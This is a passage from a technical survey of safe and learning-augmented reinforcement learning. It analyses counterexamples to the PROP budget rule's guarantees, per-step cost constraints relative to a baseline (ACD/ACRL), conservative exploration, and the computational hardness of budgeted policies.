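If no estimate is wrong by more than a constant Δ, the loss exceeds the accumulated error by at most 2Δ. Li and colleagues conclude that bad advice either loses no more than a constant or makes the accumulated error positive. In the second case, they choose β large enough to reduce the budget to zero, and the baseline takes over. For consistency, they argue that PROP keeps following the learned policy when the estimates are perfect, because their average error is zero.

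The written proof gives aₜ the opposite sign, which is harmless because only the size of aₜ matters. It also counts v₀ as the temporal-difference error of step 0. PROP cannot observe that error, and the sum in the budget rule starts at step 1.

### Overestimates that produce no errors

The missing v₀ can hide a loss of any size. One example is a problem with one state and T steps, in which the action is the probability p of choosing option A over option B. The cost is 0.5 + 0.5p, so A costs 1 and B costs 0.5. The baseline always plays B, which is optimal, and ROB is 1.

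Suppose the learned policy's estimate at step t is

Q̃ₜ(p) = (T − t) + (1 − p).

This is lowest at p = 1, so the learned policy recommends A. PROP starts by playing A and incurs a cost of 1. The estimated future cost falls by exactly 1, so the temporal-difference error is zero. The same happens at every step, and PROP plays A throughout, for a total cost of T. The optimal cost is T/2, which makes PROP's ratio 2 for every β and every horizon.

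The estimates for A are correct, because playing A throughout costs 1 per step. Only the estimates for B are wrong, and PROP never tries B. In the identity, v₀ equals the loss, T/2. Li and colleagues derive the constant Δ from their basic assumptions. This example satisfies those assumptions, but here Δ has to grow with T.

The ratio can also be much larger than 2. If A costs 50 and the estimates change to 50(T − t) + (1 − p), all the errors are still zero and the ratio is 100. The budget rule therefore has no finite robustness bound unless something limits the error in the estimates.

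An operator who knew that the baseline costs about 0.5 per step could reject this advice at once, because the advice's estimated total cost is at least twice the baseline's, but the budget rule does not make that comparison.

Li and colleagues add a condition in a later version of the paper, dated February 2024 in the US National Science Foundation's repository. The difference between the estimated and true Q-values must be o(T), meaning it grows more slowly than the horizon. This rules out the example above, but it also narrows the meaning of robustness, which was supposed to cover any advice, however bad.

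Any lasting error in the estimated cost per step violates the new condition. Over many hours, the best policy for the toy server hall in the training environment costs about 2.09 per hour. After the operator adds servers, the best policy is full cooling, which costs 3 per hour. The outdated estimates are then too low by about 0.91 for every remaining hour, so the condition excludes the kind of change that makes a baseline necessary.

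### A budget that grows back

The later version leaves the budget rule and Theorem 5.4 unchanged, but the new condition is not enough to make the theorem true. Keep the same costs and baseline, and suppose the estimate is now

Q̃ₜ(p) = 0.5(T − t) + 0.5(1 − p).

The true Q-function is 0.5(T − t) + 0.5p, so the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.5, but following it still means choosing A. Here L_Q is 0.5, and with β = 1 the run goes as follows.

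| Step | Accumulated error | Budget | Option played | Cost | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | A | 1 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | B | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | A | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | B | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The average cost is 0.75 per step, which gives a ratio of 1.5 although ROB is 1. When PROP plays B, the cost is lower than the estimate. The lower cost is evidence in favour of the baseline, but it enters the sum as a negative error and restores the budget for the learned policy.

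No other β avoids this. The temporal-difference error after playing p is p − 0.5. The accumulated error falls only when p is below 0.5, which happens only when the accumulated error is already positive. One step lowers it by at most 0.5, so it never drops below −0.5. The values of p therefore sum to at least T/2 − 0.5, and the ratio is at least 1.5 − 0.5/T.

The proof goes wrong in the case where the sum of vₜ − aₜ stays below Δ. PROP then loses up to an additional L_Q(ηₜ − Rₜ) at each step because it stops short of the learned action. Li and colleagues include this term in an intermediate result, Theorem D.1, but omit it when they apply the theorem. In the example, this loss is 0.5 at every other step and accounts for all of PROP's regret. In the remaining case, Li and colleagues assume that the baseline keeps control once it has taken over, but the budget rule does not ensure this.

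Theorem D.1 also has a gap. It takes two bounds on the total regret and adds up the smaller one at each step. This sum need not bound the total regret, even though each original bound holds for the whole run. In the furnace example, one unlucky cut in the budget could make PROP follow the baseline for a single step, which puts the furnace out permanently. The smaller bounds then add up to at most 9, while every remaining step adds another 9 to the regret.

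### Perfect estimates and bad luck

The consistency claim fails when transitions are random. Suppose each step costs either 1 or 3, with equal probability, plus 1 − p. The learned policy has perfect estimates and plays p = 1, which is optimal and costs 2 per step on average. The baseline plays p = 0 and costs 3 per step on average.

Every coin toss produces an error of +1 or −1. With β = 1 and L_Q = 1, an accumulated error of 1 reduces the budget to zero, which happens after the first toss half the time. Over a longer run, the accumulated error is a random walk that is above zero almost half the time, and at all those steps PROP plays the baseline's action. PROP's expected ratio is 1.23 for 100 steps and approaches 1.25 as the horizon grows, halfway between the ratios of the learned policy and the baseline. The limit is the same for every fixed β > 0.

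Li and colleagues' proof avoids this only by averaging ηₜ − Rₜ over all outcomes, which lets the surplus budget in some outcomes offset the shortfall in others. After an error of −1, however, the budget is 2 and the learned action is only 1 away, so the surplus is useless. Their projection lemma correctly counts only the shortfall, whose average is positive.

The same effect appears within three hours in the toy server hall. With perfect estimates for the training environment and β = 1, PROP's average cost is 5.48 instead of 5.1. After an overheated hour, it stops following the learned policy and uses full cooling in the last hour, when cooling only adds cost.

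If transitions are deterministic, perfect estimates produce no errors at all. PROP then follows the learned policy at every step and really is 1-consistent.

### The choice of β

For robustness, Li and colleagues choose β large enough to make the budget zero whenever the accumulated error is positive. This requires β to be at least L_Q × ηₜ divided by the accumulated error. With L_Q = 1 and ηₜ = 1, β must be at least 100 for an accumulated error of 0.01, and at least 10,000 for an error of 0.0001. Since the error can be arbitrarily close to zero, no single β is large enough for every positive error. They limit β to between 0 and 1 when describing the procedure, but use values as high as 1,000 in their experiments.

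A large β also makes PROP more sensitive to bad luck. In the coin-toss problem with 10,000 steps, lowering β from 1 to 0.001 reduces the ratio from about 1.25 to 1.013. A smaller β for longer horizons can therefore limit the damage from bad luck, but it does not help against overestimates or a budget that grows back. It also slows the response to bad advice. If bad advice raises the accumulated error by 1 per step, PROP with β = 0.001 needs 1,000 steps to remove the learned policy's influence.

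### Conditions under which a similar theorem holds

A simpler rule comes close to what Theorem 5.4 promises. PROP follows the learned policy until the accumulated error exceeds a tolerance τ, then follows the baseline for the rest of the run. The guarantee needs four conditions:

- no Q-estimate is wrong by more than Δ, and Δ grows more slowly than T;
- luck in a single step changes the optimal future cost by at most G, which does not depend on T;
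- the baseline's bound ROB holds from every state and step, as well as from the start;
- the optimal cost J* is at least mT for some fixed m > 0.

Suppose PROP switches to the baseline in a state whose optimal future cost is V. The last error before the switch is at most G + 2Δ, so the accumulated error is at most τ + G + 2Δ. The cost so far equals this accumulated error plus the fall in the estimated future cost, which is at most J* − V + 2Δ. From then on, the baseline costs at most ROB × V on average. Costs are never negative, so V itself is at most J* + τ + G + 4Δ. The expected total cost is therefore at most

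ROB × (J* + τ + G + 4Δ).

If PROP never switches, its cost is below this bound too. Dividing by J* gives a ratio of ROB + o(1), provided τ also grows more slowly than T.

With perfect estimates, the accumulated error behaves like a player's losses in a fair game. If the tolerance is τ = G√(2T ln T), the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound on such losses, limits the chance that the error ever exceeds it to 1/T. A mistaken switch adds at most a constant multiple of T to the cost, so the expected added cost stays below a constant. The ratio is then 1 + O(1/T), which is slightly weaker than 1-consistency.

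For example, suppose ROB = 2, G = 1, Δ = 100 and the optimal cost is 1 per step. For 10,000 steps, the tolerance is about 429 and the robustness bound is 2.17. For 1,000,000 steps, the tolerance is about 5,257 and the bound is 2.01.

The condition on Δ is stricter than necessary. Its main role in the argument is to keep the estimated future cost from falling much faster than the true optimal cost. Overestimates can break this requirement, as in the example with no errors, but steady underestimates cannot. In the long-running server hall with extra servers, the learned policy costs 5 per hour but is estimated to cost 2.09, so the accumulated error rises by about 2.9 per hour. The tolerance over 10,000 hours is about 4,200, so PROP switches to full cooling after about 1,450 hours.

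### Nearly perfect estimates

Zhao and colleagues point out that an algorithm with the best possible combination of consistency and robustness may still perform poorly when the prediction error is small but not zero. Wierman lists smooth dependence on the prediction error as a separate goal for learning-augmented algorithms.

PROP with value advice lacks this property. Suppose there is one state, the learned policy plays the optimal action at a cost of 1 per step, and the baseline's action costs 2. The estimated future cost is 0.99 per remaining step instead of 1, but the estimates are otherwise correct. Each step then produces an error of 0.01, whichever action PROP plays. With β = 1 and L_Q = 1, the budget shrinks to zero after 100 steps and stays there. Over 1,000 steps the ratio is 1.95, close to the baseline's ratio of 2, even though every recommended action was optimal.

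If the estimate were 1.01 per step instead, the accumulated error would become negative, and PROP would follow the learned policy throughout, with a ratio of 1. Adding a tolerance reduces this sensitivity. With G set to 1, the rule from the previous section would accept errors of 0.01 per step for horizons up to about 250,000 steps.

### Experiments with a simulated robot

Li and colleagues tested the budget rule on a simulated robot that has to follow a path it does not know in advance. The state is the robot's distance from the path and its velocity in two dimensions, and the action is its acceleration. At each step, the velocity changes by a fifth of the acceleration, and the position changes by a fifth of the velocity. The baseline is model predictive control, which here amounts to a linear quadratic regulator.

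The learned policy comes from deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate Q-values. The chosen action therefore only approximates the one with the lowest estimated Q-value, whereas the theory assumes the policy takes exactly that action. Training lasted up to 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, and the results cover 5 random tests.

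In the first experiment, the robot had to follow a rose-shaped curve that stays within 2 units of the centre. DDPG alone (β = 0) never converged, because its exploratory actions made the robot unstable. Actions could be as large as 100 in each direction. An action of that size changes the velocity by 20 and so moves the robot 4 units a step later, twice the curve's greatest distance from the centre. The average reward was highest for β between 5 and 25, and the temporal-difference error settled clearly at β = 10. Li and colleagues did not tune β.

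The second experiment changed the environment during training. Random disturbances had a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.05 for the first 700 episodes, and a mean of −0.5 for the last 300. PROP earned high rewards before the change and recovered quickly afterwards, with β = 10 when actions could range from −100 to 100 and β = 1 when they could range from −5 to 5.

These results suggest that keeping a learning policy near a regulator can stabilise its training, but they are weak evidence for Theorem 5.4. The path in the first experiment was fixed and the disturbances in the second varied little around their mean, so neither tested how PROP performs when random outcomes are unfavourable. The experiments did not include a perfect learned policy or deliberately inflated value estimates. Since training continued after the disturbances changed, the recovery may be due as much to relearning as to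 the smaller budget. The comparisons varied β but did not include PROP with a fixed λ, so they do not measure what value advice adds to black-box advice. Episodes of 100 steps are too short to test a term that vanishes over long horizons.

For linear systems with this type of baseline, Li and colleagues prove a separate limit on the state that does not depend on the quality of the estimates. If disturbances never exceed d and the budget never exceeds R, the state never exceeds

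C(d + bR)/(1 − κ),

where C and the decay rate κ describe how quickly the baseline brings the system back, and b limits the effect of an action. In the scalar system whose baseline halves the state at each step, disturbances of up to 0.1 and a budget of up to 0.5 keep the state within 1.2 of zero. This limit assumes that the baseline can always apply its full correction. It explains why a small budget prevents instability even while the learned policy is still poor.

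Wierman also demonstrates PROP on electric-vehicle charging at Caltech, where demand changed when drivers began to pay for charging and again when a stay-at-home order took effect. The baseline used a model of the battery dynamics, while the learned policy could also learn effects the model left out. According to the slides, PROP benefited from the learned policy and remained robust to the shifts. Such shifts can also make the budget rule unreliable, because rewards fall under every policy when fewer cars arrive, so the accumulated error can rise even if the learned policy's actions are still the best available.

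## Bounding cost at every step of every episode

PROP's guarantees limit expected cost, so an individual run can still overheat an operator's servers. Yang and colleagues designed an algorithm that also limits the cost of each run. They separate reward from cost, which earlier sections treated as one quantity. The reward, such as energy saved, should be high on average, but the cost, such as overheating or delay, must never rise far above the baseline's, even while the agent is still learning.

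### Four safety promises

In the toy server hall's training environment, the optimal policy costs 3 in 81% of runs, 13 in 9% and 15 in 10%. Full cooling costs 3 every hour. Suppose the operator uses full cooling's running totals of 3, 6 and 9 as limits.

| Promise | What it requires | Does the optimal policy meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| In expectation | An average total of at most 9 | Yes (5.1) |
| With probability 80% | A total of at most 9 in at least 80% of runs | Yes (81%) |
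| In every episode | A total of at most 9 in every run | No (up to 15) |
| At every step of every episode | Running totals of at most 3, 6 and 9 in every run | No (up to 14 after two hours) |

The last two promises differ when the limit rises over time. A run with hourly costs of 7, 1 and 1 ends within the limit of 9 but exceeds the limits of 3 after the first hour and 6 after the second. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a car, which cannot run on fuel it has only in expectation or will get only later.

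"With high probability" has two meanings in this literature. In the table, it refers to the random outcomes of a run. More often it refers to the learner's data. For example, with probability 95%, the estimates are good enough that every policy the learner tries has an acceptable expected cost, although a single run of such a policy can still have an unacceptable cost.

With a suitable cost, a limit on expected cost can imply a bound on the first kind of probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/n to each unsafe step and −δ/n to each safe one, where n is the number of steps. The total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of at least one unsafe step. For δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs are safe throughout.

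### What constrained reinforcement learning assumes

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), for example, the limit applies to the expected total cost of an episode, and the agent has to learn the transition probabilities.

To respect such a limit while it learns, an agent usually needs a policy that is already safe with some room to spare. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much that room matters when the costs are unknown. The agent first estimates the safe policy's cost until it is confident that the policy meets every limit. With n limits, K episodes, a largest possible episode cost of d and a smallest margin of ρ, this takes at most

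1 + 8d² ln(4nK/δ)/ρ²

episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ/2. For one limit, 100,000 episodes, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 12,700 episodes if the margin is 1 and about 50,900 if it is 0.5.

Some papers call such methods "anytime". In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the word means that the policy satisfies its expected-cost limit after every training update, not at every step of a run. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) adds that, with finitely many episodes, even this guarantee can hold only with some probability, because the agent must estimate the expected costs from data.

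### Conservative exploration

In conservative exploration, a baseline policy sets the limit. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) requires the agent to earn at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's reward at all times while it learns. Most of the difficulty is deciding which reward to compare.

Garcelon and colleagues take the sequence of policies that the learner has actually chosen and compare its expected reward with the baseline's. They use this measure because the alternatives have problems. A policy's long-run average reward can be far from what it earns early on. The rewards actually received are too noisy, since even the optimal policy can have an unlucky run. The learner's expected reward, averaged over everything it might have observed and done, cannot be estimated from the one history it has.

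The CUCRL2 algorithm builds a set of models that fit the data. It finds the policy with the best reward under the most favourable model, then evaluates that policy under the least favourable one. If the total expected reward would still meet the condition, the agent uses the new policy. Otherwise, it follows the baseline. The condition holds at every step with high probability, and regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, as it does without the condition.

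The proof requires finitely many states and actions, and every policy must eventually reach every state from every other. This excludes permanent damage, such as a broken machine that nobody can repair. Garcelon and colleagues also assume that the baseline's average reward and the effect of its starting state are known, but they describe a more cautious version that doesn't need this assumption. In an inventory problem with 70,000 steps, where the baseline earned 0.565 per step against an optimum of 0.603, CUCRL2 always met the condition. The same learning algorithm often violated the condition in the first 15,000 steps when it was not enforced.

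*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to continuous problems without a model of the transitions. The method estimates how well a new policy would do by reweighting data from the policies already used.

A cumulative condition of this kind lets the agent use reward from earlier episodes to make up for a poor later one. Suppose the baseline earns 10 per episode and α is 0.1. After nine episodes with the baseline, the agent has earned 90, the total required for ten episodes, so the tenth may have an expected reward of zero.

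Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, rule this out by requiring an expected reward above a threshold in every episode. Their algorithm, StepMix, mixes the baseline's action probabilities with those of an optimistic policy, and gives the optimistic policy more weight only while a pessimistic estimate of the mixture's expected reward stays above the threshold. The threshold adds regret that, apart from logarithmic factors, does not grow with the number of episodes but grows as the tolerated loss shrinks. The agent can also learn its baseline from past data if there is enough of it.

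They illustrate their goal with a robot that should suffer no damage while it learns to walk. Their condition does not ensure this, because it concerns the expected reward of each episode, and a policy with a high expected reward can still occasionally make the robot fall.

### How a bound on single runs becomes possible

Garcelon and colleagues say it is impossible to match the baseline's actual rewards at every step. Suppose each step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. If the agent's and the baseline's costs are drawn independently, there is a one-in-four chance that the agent's first step costs 3 and the baseline's costs 1. The agent then exceeds a limit of 1.1 times the baseline's cost on the first step, even if the two policies are identical.

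Yang and colleagues avoid this by comparing the agent's run with the run the baseline would have had under the same sequence of transition and cost functions. An agent that copies the baseline then has exactly the baseline's cost, so at least one policy always meets the constraint.

For every step h of every episode, their anytime-competitive constraint is

Jₕ ≤ (1 + α)Jₕ† + hb,

where Jₕ is the agent's total cost over the first h steps and Jₕ† is the baseline's. The cost allowance α is relative, and b is an additional amount per step. With α = 0.1 and b = 0, the agent may never have spent more than 10% above what the baseline would have spent. The bound is relative, so if bad luck would make the baseline's run cost 1,000, the agent's run may cost 1,100.

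The agent cannot observe Jₕ†, because it never sees the costs on the baseline's path. It must also leave enough room for the later effects of its current action. Yang and colleagues solve both problems with the Lipschitz constants and the telescoping property introduced earlier.

### From one deviation to an allowance

Suppose the agent departs from the baseline's action by one unit. The cost k steps later changes by at most

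w(0) = L_c, and w(k) = L_c(1 + L_π)L_f p(k − 1) for k ≥ 1.

Here L_c, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the cost, the transitions and the baseline, and p describes how the gap between two runs under the baseline fades. The deviation moves the next state by at most L_f, and the gap then changes according to p. The factor 1 + L_π appears because the gap affects cost both directly and through the baseline's response to the state.

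Adding up these effects for all deviations so far gives eᵢ, the largest possible difference between the agent's cost cᵢ at step i and the baseline's. If no step can cost less than a known minimum m, the baseline's cost was therefore at least

ĉᵢ = max{m, cᵢ − eᵢ}.

For example, if the agent incurred a cost of 3 and its deviations could have changed the cost by at most 0.2, the baseline's cost would have been at least 2.8.

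The decision algorithm, ACD, keeps a running allowance D. Yang and colleagues call it the allowed deviation, although its unit is cost. It starts at D₁ = αm + b, the smallest amount by which the limit can exceed the baseline's cost in the first step. Let dₕ be the agent's deviation at step h, and let Γₕ be the sum of the weights w(0), w(1) and so on up to the end of the episode. By Corollary 4.2, the allowance then changes as follows:

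Dₕ = max{Dₕ₋₁ − Γₕ₋₁dₕ₋₁, Rₕ₋₁} + αm + b.

The first term in the maximum is whatever remains of the old allowance. The second recalculates the allowance from the costs observed so far:

Rₕ₋₁ = (the sum of (1 + α)ĉᵢ − cᵢ over past steps) − (the largest effect that past deviations can still have).

ACD then plays the action nearest to the learned one among those within a distance Dₕ/Γₕ (the deviation budget) of the baseline's action. Since D is never negative, the baseline's action is always available. If the constants are correct, the constraint holds at every step for any learned policy, including an untrained one.

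The formula for R leaves out the b earned in each earlier step. Adding (h − 1)b to it would still be safe and would give the agent more freedom.

### The first step in the scalar system

In the scalar system, the baseline u = −0.7x halves the state at each step, and the total weight Γ on a deviation is 5.08 over a long horizon, as calculated earlier. If the minimum cost is 1, α is 0.1 and b is 0, then D₁ is 0.1, so the first action may differ from the baseline's by at most 0.1/5.08, or about 0.02. In state 1, the baseline action is −0.7, so if the learned policy recommends −0.3, ACD uses −0.68.

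A 10% cost allowance thus gives the agent very little freedom at first. If actions range from −0.25 to 0.25, an agent that wants the full range from the first step needs α = 2.54, which lets costs reach 3.54 times the baseline's. Alternatively, the agent can follow the baseline while its allowance accumulates. If every step costs 1, the allowance reaches 2.54 after 25 steps, and the agent can then choose any action once. If gaps between runs did not fade, the first deviation in a 100-step episode could be at most 0.0005.

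ACD is stricter than it needs to be to guarantee safety. It counts a deviation's entire future effect against the allowance at once, but most of the effect comes later, when the limit has also risen. If the agent deviates in the first step and then follows the baseline, the tightest point is after the second step, when the extra cost is at most 3.04 times the deviation and the limit allows 0.2. A first deviation of 0.066, over three times what ACD permits, would therefore be safe.

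With discrete actions, the agent has to build up enough slack for a whole deviation before it can deviate at all. In a long-running version of the toy server hall, reduced cooling counts as a deviation of 1 from full cooling. The heat penalty of 10 makes L_c = 10, and the weight is 20, with 10 for the current hour and 10 for the next. With α = 0.1, ACD must run full cooling for 67 hours before it can try reduced cooling for one hour. If it accounted for the possible costs exactly, it would need only 25 hours of full cooling first.

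### How the allowance grows

The costs the agent observes can speed up this process. Suppose it uses its entire first budget of 0.0197 and incurs a cost of 3. The baseline's cost was then at least 2.98, so the limit is well above the known minimum. R₁ is 0.198, the new allowance is 0.298, and the next deviation can be up to 0.059.

Good advice can increase the allowance further. In the earlier example with a cost of 1 + |x − 0.1|, the baseline stays at 0 and has a cost of 1.1 per step, while the best policy has a cost of 1. With α = 0.1 and perfect advice, ACD starts with deviations of about 0.02 but reaches the best state by step 13 and stays there. If the advice is always −0.25, ACD's cost settles at about 1.14, below the limit of 1.21. PROP with λ = 0.2 has a long-run cost of 1.07 with the perfect advice and 1.24 with the constant advice.

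This works because any run whose costs stay below (1 + α)m satisfies the constraint, whatever cost the baseline would have incurred. In other cases, the agent gets no credit for incurring less cost than the baseline. If it incurs a cost of 2 where the baseline would have incurred 3, it can conclude only that the baseline's cost would have been at least 2 − eᵢ, so it has no evidence that its own cost was lower.

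### Learning a policy under the constraint

Since ACD changes the learned policy's actions, a policy trained without it may rely on actions that ACD will not allow. Yang and colleagues therefore train the policy with ACD in place. In their learning algorithm, ACRL, the state also includes the allowance D and the episode's past costs and deviations. The policy can then learn when to save its allowance and when a deviation is worth using it.

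This enlarged state grows with the length of the episode. Yang and colleagues recognise this as a practical problem and suggest summarising the history in a few features. If p(k) = κᵏ, a summary loses nothing, because the agent needs only D, the running sum of (1 + α)ĉᵢ − cᵢ, and a sum of past deviations that is discounted by κ at every step.

The agent does not know the probabilities of the different transition functions, so ACRL learns them in each episode as follows:

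1. It keeps a confidence set of all distributions whose predictions are close enough to those of the best fit to past data.
2. It picks the distribution in this set that promises the highest reward.
3. It computes the best policy for that distribution, taking ACD's limits into account.
4. It runs the policy through ACD and adds the new observations to its data.

Choosing the most promising distribution encourages exploration. A wrong choice can lower the reward but cannot break the cost constraint, because ACD does not use the estimated distribution.

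Yang and colleagues measure regret against the policy with the highest expected reward when there is no cost constraint. Over K episodes of T steps, with high probability, it is at most

K × (loss from the constraint) + Õ(√(T³V²K)),

where V bounds the total reward of an episode and Õ hides logarithmic factors. This form assumes that the transition distribution depends linearly on a fixed number of unknown parameters. In Theorem 5.1, the loss from the constraint is at most the expected sum, over the steps of an episode, of

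L_Q × [η − (αm + b + G)/Γₕ]⁺.

Here η is the largest distance between the baseline's actions and those of the best unconstrained policy, and L_Q is the most reward that a unit of action can change. G is the increase in the allowance from observed costs, max{Rₕ₋₁, 0}. (The written proof has an inequality the wrong way round, but reversing its signs gives the stated result.)

Suppose the constraint reduces reward by 0.5 per episode and learning reduces it by a total of 10√K over K episodes. The average loss per episode is then 1.5 after 100 episodes and 0.6 after 10,000, and it never falls below 0.5.

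More data cannot remove this remaining loss, because the agent would give up the same reward even if it knew the transition distribution exactly. Some of the loss is due to the constraint, which rules out policies that earn more by letting costs rise too far. The rest comes from ACD. For example, suppose every step costs exactly 1 whatever the agent does, but the engineer can only be sure that L_c is at most 1. No action can break the constraint, yet ACD still starts with a budget of 0.02. Theorem 5.1 gives an upper bound on regret, so it does not show how much of the loss a less cautious algorithm could avoid, although Yang and colleagues describe the regret as inevitable.

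### The carbon-aware computing experiment

Yang and colleagues test ACRL on a simulated data centre that can postpone some of its work. Each hour, the agent decides how much computing energy to use. The reward combines revenue with penalties for energy use beyond the available renewable supply and for sudden changes. The cost of poor service is x² + x + 1, where x is the remaining workload. The baseline schedules as much computing as possible to keep this cost low.

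The simulation uses California's hourly renewable generation in 2019 and CPU use from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The agent trained on 4,000 episodes derived from the first three months and was tested on the last two. The comparison includes ordinary reinforcement learning and constrained reinforcement learning, which limits only the average cost.

| Result | α = 2, b = 2 | α = 6, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
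| Violations, constrained reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 58.6% |
| Violations, any policy run through ACD | 0% | 0% |

Constrained reinforcement learning kept its average cost within the limit in both cases. It probably broke the per-step limit more often at α = 6 because that setting also raised the limit on average cost.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had a worst total cost of 5,016, compared with 35 for the baseline. ACD kept even a randomly initialised policy within the limits, although that policy's regret was very high, at 61 to 64.5. At the same α and b, ACRL always had lower regret than a policy trained without ACD and then run through it. A stricter constraint increased the final regret but sped up learning, because it left fewer policies to explore.

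These limits are much looser than the 10% in the scalar example. With b = 2, costs may reach three times the baseline's plus 2 per hour when α = 2, and seven times the baseline's plus 2 per hour when α = 6. The experiment does not show how much reward ACRL can earn when costs must stay close to the baseline's. Yang and colleagues report the minimum cost of 1 but not the Lipschitz constants or the function p that ACD used. The cost function has no single Lipschitz constant unless the workload is bounded, and the simulated processing rate follows a normal distribution, which is unbounded. The absence of violations is good evidence that the limits hold on these test data, but readers cannot check whether the theorem covers the simulation.

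A second experiment concerns a small data centre that runs AI models on battery power and incurs a carbon cost when the battery runs out. The minimum cost is zero, so the initial allowance comes entirely from b, which was 6. Constrained reinforcement learning, which gives a weaker guarantee, had lower regret than ACRL with α = 5, as expected. Raising α to 7 reduced ACRL's regret.

### What the agent has to know

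Besides the Lipschitz constants and the function p, ACD needs the minimum cost m. Underestimating m is safe, as is overestimating the others, but overestimating m or underestimating the others can break the constraint. The table shows how misestimation affects the first deviation in the scalar system, again with α = 0.1 and b = 0.

| Constant | True value | Value used | First deviation | Constraint still guaranteed? |
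|---|---|---|---|---|
| None wrong | – | – | 0.020 | Yes |
| κ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.005 | Yes |
| L_f | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.011 | Yes |
| m | 1 | 0.5 | 0.010 | Yes |
| m | 1 | 2 | 0.039 | No |
| L_c | 1 | 0.25 | 0.079 | No |

Errors that preserve safety can still cause a lasting loss of performance. In the example with cost 1 + |x − 0.1|, an agent that assumes m is 0.5 can no longer confirm that a cost near 1 is below the limit. It settles at a state of about 0.038 instead of 0.1 and gets only 38% of the possible improvement, however good the advice is.

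Errors in L_c or m can be unsafe. Suppose the cost is 1 + |x| + |u|, the system starts at 0 and the agent takes L_c to be 0.25. Bad advice that always pushes in the same direction then breaks the limit by the third step, and the cost per step eventually exceeds the baseline's by at least 0.19 instead of the permitted 0.1. If the agent instead takes m to be 2, it counts the baseline's cost as 2 in steps where it is actually 1. The agent's allowance can then grow by 1.2 per step instead of 0.1, so the agent soon permits almost any action.

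Estimates from data tend to err in the unsafe direction. The largest rate of change in a data set cannot exceed the true Lipschitz constant, and the smallest observed cost cannot fall below the true minimum. An engineer therefore needs either physical knowledge of the system or a generous safety margin.

Yang and colleagues leave milder assumptions to future work. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) similarly combines a trusted controller with a learned one to manage the water supply of critical buildings, with a worst-case safety limit for every problem instance. Its analysis shows the same kind of trade-off between that limit and savings in cost and carbon.

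### Absolute budgets and hard computations

A limit relative to the baseline is not enough when a resource is finite, such as fuel in a tank. McMahan and Zhu require the running total cost to stay within a fixed budget B at every step with probability one. They show that the agent has to remember how much of the budget it has used. For example, suppose the budget is 1 and the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the second step, the agent can get a reward of 100 at a cost of 1, or no reward at no cost. If it remembers the first cost, it can take the reward whenever that cost was 0, for an average of 50. Otherwise it must always decline, because accepting could bring the total cost to 2.

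Their method includes the amount spent so far in the state and removes every action that might exceed the budget. Any standard algorithm can then solve the resulting MDP. The method requires knowing every cost that an action can produce, whereas ACD requires only bounds on how quickly costs change. The number of states also grows with the precision of the costs. With a budget of 100, whole-number costs give at most 101 possible totals, but costs with six decimal places give about 100 million.

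Finding the best policy under such a budget is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. This is true even with one state, two actions and no randomness. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. At each step, the agent can take or leave one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost.

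The knapsack problem is also a special case of finding the best policy under the anytime-competitive constraint. Suppose the weight limit is W, the first step costs W/α whatever the agent does, and the baseline then takes no items. With b = 0, the agent's total cost may exceed the baseline's by up to W at every later step, so finding the best policy means solving the knapsack problem. ACD is fast because it only checks a sufficient condition for each action instead of searching for the best policy that meets the constraint.

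Efficient algorithms can find a near-optimal policy when there is a single budget. McMahan and Zhu round the costs so that the policy earns at least the optimal reward but may slightly exceed the budget. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the optimal reward in time polynomial in the problem size and the required accuracy. It assumes that rewards are either non-negative or not too large.

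With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets all of them is NP-hard. An agent with a baseline avoids this difficulty if every limit is relative to that baseline, because the baseline's action always satisfies all the limits. ACD could then calculate a deviation budget for each cost and use the smallest.

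## Advice for an agent that is still learning the MDP

PROP acts in a single run, so it must decide at each step how far to trust its advice. An agent that runs thousands of episodes in the same MDP can test the advice and learn from the results. Good advice then reduces how much the agent needs to explore.

### The cost of exploration

In the standard setting, an MDP has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts T steps. The agent plays K episodes (N = KT steps) without knowing the costs or transition probabilities beforehand. Its regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the expected cost of the policy it used minus the optimal expected cost.

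If no step costs more than 1, the best possible algorithm's worst-case regret grows as T√(SAN), up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the average regret per episode is about 3.2 over a million episodes and about 0.32 over 100 million, where an episode can cost at most 10. The regret is this high because the agent must try every action in every state often enough to rule it out.

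In *Can Q-learning be Improved with Advice?*, Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra give the agent a table of predicted Q-values, one for each state, action and step. The table could come from a simulator whose physics is slightly wrong, or from an earlier clinical trial of a similar treatment. The agent receives it once, at the start. Many earlier results on predicted rewards need a new prediction at every step, and in noisy problems those predictions would have to match the noise as well as the average. (*Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) takes this other route, with a predicted loss for every state and action in each round.)

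### The distillation condition

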